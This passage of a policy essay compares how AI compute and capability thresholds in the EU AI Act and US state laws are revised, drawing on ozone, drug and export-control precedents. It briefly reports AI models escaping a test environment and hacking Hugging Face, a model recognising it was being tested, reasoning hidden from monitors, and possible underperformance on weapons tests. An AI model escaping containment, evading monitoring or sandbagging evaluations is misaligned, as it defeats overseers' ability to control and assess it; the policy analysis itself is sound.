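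The panel's early work has focused on leading developers. It helped the Commission's AI Office write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment. In November 2026 its members were still discussing the scope of their work on evaluations, cyber risk, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The panel may eventually identify a dangerous model below the threshold, but it has had little time to look for one.

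Providers of models above the threshold can contest the classification when they notify the Commission. If the Commission accepts their argument, it can exempt a harmless model without raising the threshold for everyone.

These two routes could keep the rule fairly accurate even with an old threshold. But each case takes staff time, and outsiders cannot easily tell how well the routes work. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. No list seems to be public yet, so researchers cannot check which models the Commission has covered or excused.

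### How 10^26 survived in American law

The American figure comes from President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. This threshold was to apply only until the Secretary had defined those conditions.

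A government department could change the threshold without a vote in Congress, but the arrangement was also easy to abolish. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, and the threshold had not changed in that time.

Eight months later, California used the same figure in SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models. New York and Illinois followed, so three states now use a threshold that federal officials had meant to replace. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in the executive order.

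When Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, the figure was more than two and a half years old. If algorithmic efficiency had tripled each year since the executive order, developers could have matched a 10^26 FLOP model from October 2023 with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP by then. If it had grown tenfold each year, they would have needed only about 2 × 10^23. The lower estimate is less certain because efficiency gains may be smaller in small training runs.

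### Yearly advice in California

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the main definitions in the state's AI law, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents this requirement as a response to "scope creep", as more developers cross the threshold over time.

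The department cannot change the definitions itself. Legislators can ignore its advice, and they have to pass another statute to adopt it. Californian statutes normally take effect on the January 1 after they pass, so a change recommended on January 1, 2027 would usually apply from the start of 2028. Legislators could make it immediate only by passing it as an urgent measure, with a two-thirds vote in each house.

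If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, that delay would use up a tenfold margin even if the department made the right recommendation and the legislature adopted it at the first opportunity.

The legislature also foresaw that the law might miss dangerous models. In a finding in the bill, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), it accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The European Commission could respond to such a model by designating it, but California's legislators would have to write a new law, probably after someone had shown that the model was dangerous.

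### What the revenue test changes

SB 53 sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" as one that also has annual gross revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Other frontier developers have lighter duties, chiefly a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

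A company counts as large only if it meets both the compute and revenue conditions, so the revenue test cannot bring in a model that falls below the compute threshold. The test does make an ageing threshold less burdensome for small companies. As computing gets cheaper and more of them pass 10^26, they remain free of the heaviest duties, so legislators have less reason to raise the figure. The European rules have no comparable revenue test, so governments that want to spare their smaller firms have to ask for a higher compute threshold.

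Revenue can also be a poor guide to danger. A start-up with wealthy investors may train a very large model before it earns much revenue, and a small company can cheaply fine-tune or distil a capable one.

New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer by what it spent, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. That version covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It also covered a smaller model distilled from a frontier model if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million.

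In 2026 New York replaced the spending test with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives a final definition of a frontier model based on 10^26 operations, with no separate figure for distilled models. New York seems to have dropped the rule that best matched how developers now build small, capable models. The rule's $5 million threshold had a flaw, since the same sum buys more computation every year, but it at least addressed a gap that the other laws leave open.

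The new law also lets an office in New York's Department of Financial Services make rules. Those rules could help with details, but an agency usually cannot change a number set by statute.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the state's new law, SB 315, closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California and New York but adds compulsory independent audits. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026), would have required a state department to review the definitions and recommend updates. Its last recorded action was a referral to the House Rules Committee in February 2026.

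The table gives each threshold's age in December 2026, counted from when lawmakers agreed on or enacted it. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | Age | Fastest lawful change | Changes to the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 3 years | Delegated act, with up to three months for objections (six if extended) | None |
| 2023 US executive order | 10^26 | Revoked after almost 15 months | Decision by the Secretary of Commerce | None |
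| California SB 53 | 10^26, plus $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties | 14 months | New statute, effective at once with a two-thirds vote | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26, plus $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties | 12 months | Normally a new statute | None, but a revenue test replaced the spending test |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26, plus $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties | 5 months | Normally a new statute | None |

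The state laws are too recent for the lack of changes to mean much. The European case is more informative, because the Commission has had the power to change its threshold since August 2024 and has spent over a year considering whether to do so.

### Why the Commission may have held back

Updating the threshold is difficult partly because people who want a new figure disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) cites Epoch AI's finding that Large 2, a model from the French company Mistral AI, had crossed the existing threshold. But anyone worried about dangerous abilities spreading to small models has good reason to want a lower one.

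The AI Act does not settle the argument, because Recital 111 gives two reasons for adjusting the figure that can conflict. Better algorithms favour lowering it, while more efficient hardware can favour raising it.

France and Germany have a stronger argument in the recital's definition of high-impact capabilities, which covers those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The largest training runs have used dozens of times as much compute as the threshold, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 will rarely meet that definition. On this reading, the Commission should raise the threshold as the best models improve. But if the danger depends on a model's absolute capability, a higher threshold would leave more of it outside the rules.

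Keeping the threshold at 10^25 lets the Commission avoid choosing between these views. That may be politically easiest even if hardly anyone thinks it is still the best figure.

Companies also value predictability, which Bertuzzi weighs against the need to keep up with the market. A developer plans a large training run well in advance and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. If the threshold fell during the run, the developer could acquire duties it had not budgeted for. Raising the threshold would cause fewer problems, although some companies would have spent money complying with rules that no longer applied to them. These are good reasons to give notice of changes and to avoid frequent ones, but weaker reasons to leave the threshold alone for three years.

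As the Commission prepared to start enforcement, its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Kumar and Manning forecast that about twice that many models will be above the threshold by the end of 2026, though not all of them will be on sale in Europe. The start of enforcement also coincided with an emergency, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

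A staff shortage explains why the Commission would not want to lower the threshold, since it would then have more models to supervise, but not why it hasn't raised the threshold to reduce its workload. Deciding what the new number should be and defending it to governments and companies is much harder than drafting the amendment. Drafting can't be the main obstacle, because the legal change is a single number and the Commission already has expert reports on it.

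Lobbying may have contributed, but there is little public evidence of it. France and Germany spoke up for local firms, but that doesn't prove the firms wrote the governments' position. New York's amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which benefited developers but doesn't show who asked for it. In Europe, successful lobbying for a higher threshold should have raised it, but the lobbying may instead have helped produce a stalemate by making a lower threshold politically difficult.

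The Commission can let the stalemate continue because it has no deadline for a decision. Article 97 does require it to report on its use of these powers around the end of October 2028, nine months before their first five-year term ends. By then the threshold will be almost five years old.

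## Would thresholds based on capability stay current for longer?

A capability threshold does not need revising when training takes less compute. If lawmakers set the threshold at the ability to help design a new weapon, a model with that ability crosses it whether its training took 10^26 FLOP or 10^23. But someone has to find out what the model can do, and a test that is very hard for the best models can become useless in little more than a year. The companies that set capability thresholds also decide whether their models have crossed them, and at least one company has reworded its thresholds several times.

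### Strong models below the American line

New evidence for the capability approach came in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many used far less. These included models that were the most capable available when they came out. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and noted that 10^26 FLOP is the threshold in the Californian and New York laws.

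Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects this to continue. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one training run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. It would still need a great deal of computing power for experiments and for generating training data, but a threshold for single runs would not count much of that.

McCandlish's statement suggests that training compute has become a less reliable guide to the strongest models since March 2025, when the data from Mertens and colleagues end. But Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, and it had a reason to publicise the point because it had been arguing since June for a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers. A capability threshold would apply to these models however little compute was used to train them.

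### From a dangerous ability to a duty

A capability threshold starts with a written description of an ability that would be too dangerous without safeguards. The developer then designs a test, decides what result would count as crossing the threshold, and commits to certain duties if a model crosses it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework dating from 2023, works this way.

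CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, concerns new weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The main barrier to making them today is that very few people have the expertise. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of those specialists at every step from designing an agent to deploying it.

Developers can't ask people to make a real weapon to test how much a model helps, so they use substitutes. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one method, in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without a model's help. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helped.

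Anthropic also used experts to test Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. Some worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and others on one about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often cited research that was only superficially relevant, and it overestimated how original its ideas were.

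Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what score would have changed it. The description and the test are quite detailed, but Anthropic sets the pass mark by judgement after seeing the results.

Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was well short of the capability thresholds. Before releasing a model that had crossed one, Anthropic had to put stronger safeguards in place and check that they were enough. A rewrite in February 2026 added regular public reports on the risks from all the company's deployed models.

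A model's safeguards can also determine who may use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply for Mythos.

### When tests stop measuring

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

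A standard formula from educational testing shows why a saturated test is uninformative. It predicts a score from the test-taker's ability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals a test's difficulty, it scores 50%, and one more unit of ability raises the score to 73%. At 97.6%, the same gain in ability raises the score only to 99.1%, a difference testers could easily mistake for noise.

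An index that combines many benchmarks can stay current for much longer than any single benchmark. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to a method that Anthropic uses in its own evaluations, explains how statisticians can place models and benchmarks on a common scale of ability and difficulty. Testers can then add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate, and they do not have to run every model on every benchmark. However, the index cannot show which score is dangerous, because it measures general ability and a threshold like CB-2 concerns a specific ability.

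Saturation is a particular problem for safety tests because developers mostly use them to rule danger out. A model that fails an easy test of laboratory knowledge is unlikely to replace a leading specialist, but one that passes may still be far from doing so, and the developer needs a harder and more expensive test to find out.

In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, had already warned in a call for research proposals that capability tests were "not on track" for the role that governments and companies expected them to play.

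### Effort and judgement

A test result also depends on how hard the testers tried. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But later results from McFadyen and colleagues on inference compute suggest that the same model could fall below a capability threshold in a test that uses little compute and above it in one that uses a lot.

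Even a numerical threshold may not make it clear when the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Even a precise estimate would have left room for argument, because capabilities do not necessarily improve faster by the same factor as research.

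Anthropic published two different answers within two days. In the system card for Mythos 5.2 (the report on the model's tests and risks), dated 9 November, it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a securities filing on 10 November, it said that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since one statement is about a single model and the other about the company's research. Mowshowitz disagreed with the assessment of the model.

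Mowshowitz had a different worry about the biology tests. Each model does a little better than the last, and each time Anthropic has to decide whether the increase is large enough to matter. Somebody may eventually find a way round the errors of judgement that now limit the models, which could then suddenly become much more useful. Mowshowitz was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". The tests give reasonable evidence about Mythos 5.2 as Anthropic tested it, but much weaker evidence about what people will manage with the same model and better tools a few months later.

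### Companies that rewrite their own thresholds

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its policy. Some revisions dealt only with matters such as governance, but several changed the thresholds. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and split its threshold for AI research into two levels. In spring 2026 it reworded two thresholds within eight weeks.

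| Threshold | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI research (April 2026) | AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | The doubling must be in the progress of AI capabilities overall, not in researchers' productivity |
| New chemical and biological weapons (May 2026) | The model could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | The model could "functionally substitute" for scarce, world-leading expertise |

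Anthropic explained that readers had found the first wording ambiguous. It chose the reading that requires capabilities to improve twice as fast, rather than the one that requires researchers to become twice as productive. A company would probably reach the chosen threshold later, possibly much later, because progress also depends on computing power.

The change to CB-2 is harder to assess. The new wording seems more demanding in one respect, because a model can help a team of experts without replacing the best specialist in the field. But it also assumes a team with more resources, which might need less from the model. In an explanation reproduced in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by the monitoring service ConductAtlas, Anthropic calls the change a clarification and argues that models that had not crossed the old threshold would not cross the new one either. That would also be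 true if Anthropic had raised the threshold. A better check would be whether a model that crossed the old threshold would still cross the new one, which Anthropic does not address in the explanation.

A company can correct a badly worded threshold in weeks, whereas the Convention's members took 600 days from the first proposal to add the Novichok agents. But the Convention's procedure also makes it hard for one government to weaken a rule that has become inconvenient. Anthropic has added some outside scrutiny. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request external reviews of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers can criticise a changed threshold, but readers still have to compare the versions to see whether the company has made it easier to satisfy.

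### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that different companies could share. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, recommended tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki published the company's own figures as a first step.

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose a text has N tokens, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared in position i. The model's average error, or loss, is

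L = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is

perplexity = e^L

If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, the same as for a random choice among four equally likely options. If the probability rises to one half, perplexity falls to 2. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

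Developers calculate this on text the model did not see in training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests on its internal code and reports the loss instead of the perplexity. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and to 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released as of November.

Perplexity has advantages over both training compute and benchmarks as a basis for thresholds. Unlike compute, it reflects better methods as well as bigger budgets. It also saturates more slowly than most benchmarks and might give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A developer can measure it after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, before using reinforcement learning to train the model to carry out tasks.

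A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

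The proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide for a penalty (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It does suggest basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, thought the proposal amounted to having no limits. That seems too harsh, since it asks companies to stop until they can provide certain evidence. But until they agree on a number, nobody can tell when they would have to stop.

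### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's figures and published Anthropic's in return. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" but objected to basing a limit on it, mainly because it doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's own models show how much a model can learn at that stage. The table compares their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index, as 机器之心 reports them.

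| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Developers made most of their progress in those years through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and a limit based on loss would not have reflected that progress.

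Mowshowitz adds that companies' scores are hard to compare. Each company splits text into tokens in its own way and tests on its own data. Anthropic's figures run from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, but they don't show that the first Claude predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra. A common limit would need a common test text, which developers would have to keep out of their training data.

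Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to manipulate. A developer could make a model's loss look worse, without weakening the finished model, by changing how pretraining ends or by testing on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. But it could lower a general capability score only by making its product worse or lying about the results.

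This defence of capability scores works well for coding or mathematics, which customers pay for. It is less convincing for the abilities that thresholds like CB-2 cover. Few customers would notice if a model underperformed on a test of weapons expertise, and nobody outside a company uses its internal models.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated checks for misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest (lower is better). Kaplan accepts that this evidence is preliminary, partly because the strongest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Models with stronger pretraining can also do more reasoning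 without writing it down, which is harder to monitor. Even without this objection, the case against using loss alone is strong enough on the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5.

### What a regulator can know before training

Heim and Koessler pointed out that a developer knows a model's training compute before training starts but can test the model's abilities only once it exists. Those abilities may still grow as people find better ways to use the model.

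Forecasting could help if it were more accurate. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would give a warning while dangerous models were still about six times larger in scale than the model being tested. In 2024 the company admitted that its methods could not make such predictions confidently.

Delay matters more when companies use their strongest models internally. In November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. If a company tested such a model only before release, the test would come too late to prevent any harm the model had already done inside the company.

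Compute thresholds are therefore better for giving regulators early notice. Capability thresholds are better for deciding what safeguards a finished model needs, provided that testers keep replacing their tests and someone other than the developer can challenge the pass mark. But a compute threshold gives early notice only if it is set low enough. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have given a regulator no notice of most of the Claude models released in 2026.

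## How have other regimes revised their lists and limits?

Regulators will have to keep revising an AI threshold whether they base it on compute or on capability. Officials have long had to revise the lists and limits for ozone-destroying chemicals, illegal drugs, powerful computers and military technology. Some brought a change into force within weeks, while others took most of a decade. The quickest were those who could act without every government's consent, but they did not always judge well. The United States revised its limits on computer exports seven times in about eight years, and at least once it relied on a forecast that soon proved wrong.

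### The Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty's annexes list these chemicals, and members must reassess the controls at least every four years in light of new science. The procedure for changing the rules depends on whether a chemical is already listed.

If a substance is already controlled under the *Montreal Protocol*, members can adjust its limits, for example by setting an earlier date for ending production. Article 2 requires six months' notice of a proposal. Members must try to reach consensus, but if they cannot, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The decision binds all members, even those that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it, and under the rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*,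 it normally takes effect six months after governments receive official notice.

On 7 December 1995, members of the Montreal Protocol adopted adjustments in Vienna to the controls on several groups of chemicals. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the changes to three of the annexes took effect for every member on 5 August 1996, 242 days later. Other adjustments took about as long. Those agreed in London, set out in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), were in force after 251 days.

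Including the notice period before the meeting, an adjustment takes about 14 months, slightly longer than an unopposed change to the chemical weapons schedules. But an objection from a small minority need not delay an adjustment, because the minority can be outvoted at the same meeting. Russia's objection to listing the Novichok agents in the chemical weapons schedules added about eight months to the process.

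Adding a new chemical is much slower because it requires an amendment, which countries have to ratify. At their 1997 meeting, members used both procedures. According to a United Nations notice, the adjustments would take effect in six months. The amendment could not take effect before 1 January 1999, and then only if at least twenty countries or regional organisations had ratified it.

The Protocol fell behind when manufacturers replaced many of the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which were not on the list. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling them in 2009. Members agreed only in October 2016, in the Kigali Amendment, which took effect on 1 January 2019, nearly ten years after the proposal. The amendment binds only the countries that have ratified it, and the United States did not ratify it until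 2022. Now that HFCs are on the list, the countries that have ratified the amendment can tighten the timetable by adjustment.

### Drug control

Two UN treaties, the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs and the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, also have schedules. A member state or the World Health Organization (WHO) can start the process of adding a drug. The WHO assesses the drug's dangers and medical value, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states, then votes. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board cannot start a change to the chemical schedules in this way.

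The Commission can list a drug under the 1961 treaty by a simple majority of members voting, and the decision applies to each country as soon as it receives notice. The 1971 treaty requires a vote of two-thirds of the Commission's members and gives governments 180 days to prepare. In exceptional circumstances, a government may apply fewer controls to a drug newly listed under the 1971 treaty, but it cannot ignore the listing altogether.

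These procedures mostly deal with one drug at a time, and chemists can slightly alter a listed drug to make an unlisted one. American officials faced this problem with fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller that illicit laboratories also make. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) describes how they responded.

If the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) finds an imminent hazard to public safety, it can temporarily put a drug on Schedule I, the strictest of five American lists, after 30 days' notice. On 29 December 2017 it said it intended to list a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances", defined by their chemical structure. The order took effect 39 days later, on 6 February 2018.

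American law already had a broader rule, much like the general-purpose criterion, that let prosecutors treat an unlisted drug as controlled if it was similar enough to a listed one and was meant for human consumption. The DEA argued that in practice this rule could control a drug less effectively than listing it by name or class. The Novichok agents were in a similar position before 2020, when the general-purpose criterion covered them but the schedules did not list them.

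The temporary order was due to expire after two years. The class included thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects, which seems to have prevented the DEA from listing it permanently through its ordinary procedure. Congress extended the order several times and made the listing permanent only in July 2025, nearly seven and a half years after the order began. The Washington Times (2025) reports that objections from Democrats had delayed permanent listing, which they feared would put too many people in prison.

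Critics also objected to the definition itself. Some of the chemicals may have no drug effect, and Filter's *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law* notes that some are less potent than fentanyl. An overly broad class does more harm here than it did with the Novichok agents, because a drug offence can carry a long mandatory prison sentence. The class is also too narrow, since it leaves out dangerous opioids that are chemically unrelated to fentanyl, such as the nitazenes.

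A 2019 bill would have defined the class by how a drug acts on opioid receptors, which is close to a capability threshold. That definition would also have covered unrelated opioids, but Congress kept the one based on structure. Other bills would have created a quick way to remove a chemical that turned out to be harmless. The 2025 act has no such provision, so the DEA has to use its usual, slower procedure.

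Listing can hamper research because scientists must register with the DEA before working with a Schedule I drug. The act reduces this burden by letting scientists who already have a registration for Schedule I or II begin certain federally funded or authorised projects within 30 days of notifying the DEA. Those already studying a drug when it is added to Schedule I may continue if they apply within 90 days. These provisions help established laboratories most, since a scientist without a registration still has to get one.

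The act also makes a broad class easier for officials to use. The Attorney General may publish a list of chemicals that belong to it, so police and customs officers can look up the common cases. A chemical that fits the definition is illegal even if it is not listed, so traffickers cannot evade the law by finding an omission.

### American limits on computer exports

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the American limit on exports of powerful computers, which can help a country design weapons. An exporter needed a licence to sell a computer above the limit to countries such as China and Russia. The limit was set on a machine's speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

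Computers improved so quickly that the limits soon covered ordinary machines. In the early 1990s the government defined a supercomputer as anything above 195 MTOPS, a speed that many personal computers exceeded by the end of the decade. *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002), both reports by GAO, Congress's audit office, give most of the later limits.

| Announced | Limit for China, Russia and similar countries |
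|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

President Clinton also revised the limits in July 1999 and February 2000. For civilian buyers, the limit rose 27-fold in the six years covered by the table, or about 1.7-fold a year on average. But the increases were uneven, and the limit rose nearly sevenfold in about a year and a half.

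The President could change the limit without a vote in Congress, but Congress made this harder after 1996. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, Congress reversed part of the earlier easing because of reports that American machines had reached Russian and Chinese military research centres. A law of November 1997 required companies to notify the government of certain sales, and any of three departments could then require a licence by objecting within ten days. The President also had to justify each new limit in a report on what foreign suppliers could offer, how armies might use the computers and what that would mean for national security.

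The 2002 increase shows how little this last requirement achieved. In August 2001 an industry coalition wrote to the government asking for a higher limit. The President sent Congress a justification on 28 December and announced the new limit in January. In the justification, the government predicted that a new type of server, performing at about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002. When GAO contacted the ten companies the government had named as suppliers, only one was making it. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally.

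GAO also found little analysis of military uses. The justification included the argument that the computers would be of limited value to countries without experience using them, but no discussion of China and Russia, which had that experience. The State Department accepted several of these criticisms but defended the decision, saying that controls no longer worked because buyers could link many smaller computers together. However, three months before the increase, a Defense Department analysis had found that such clusters could not do everything a single powerful machine could.

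That disagreement was partly about whether anyone could enforce a low limit. A 1995 Stanford University study, *Building on the Basics*, had argued that the government could not effectively control exports of some computers. A workable limit has to be above the level of those computers. The government relied on the study when it relaxed the rules in 1996. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for its conclusion and had not examined how countries of concern might use the machines. The idea of a minimum is sound, but an official who bases it on an exporter's forecast is likely to set it too high.

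By 2000 the bigger problem was the measure, MTOPS. Engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit in force that December. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was outdated because it did not reflect new processor designs or clustering. A technical committee had examined three alternatives, but none would have solved the clustering problem.

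The government kept using MTOPS for another five years and more than doubled the limit twice. Countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, agreed on a new formula in December 2005, and the United States adopted it on 24 April 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department's export-control office. The formula, called Adjusted Peak Performance, measures speed in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second. GAO (2006) reports that the President considered it more accurate and easier to calculate. The United States adopted the formula less than five months after the Wassenaar agreement, but more than five years after GAO's warning.

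### Wassenaar and the Australia Group

Wassenaar has 42 members, including the United States and Russia. They agree on lists of weapons and of "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Each government then requires export licences for the listed items under its own laws. The group works by consensus, as do the three similar groups for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological exports, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

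Regime members can sometimes reach consensus quickly. When the United States raised its computer limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 without Wassenaar's agreement, State Department officials worried that future agreements would become harder. The other members nevertheless accepted the same figure that December, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) shows. But this change relaxed a control, whereas adding a new technology to the list can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

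Russia has blocked several major additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the other members have no way to expel it. Members can still agree on less contentious changes. In December 2025 they updated the entries for lasers and cameras, among others, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

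Members that wanted stricter controls adopted them separately. France restricted exports of quantum computers and advanced semiconductor technology in February 2024. Britain, Canada, the United States and Japan had introduced similar controls by early September, and Norway followed in October. The United States encouraged others to join by waiving its licence requirement for countries with equivalent controls. SIPRI points out that governments had discussed these technologies at Wassenaar first, so the group still helped members work out what to control even when it could not approve the resulting controls.

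Separate national export controls left a gap within the European Union because goods move freely between its members. A company could send a product from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. The Commission closed this gap for some technologies with a delegated act, the same kind of measure it can use to change the AI Act's compute threshold.

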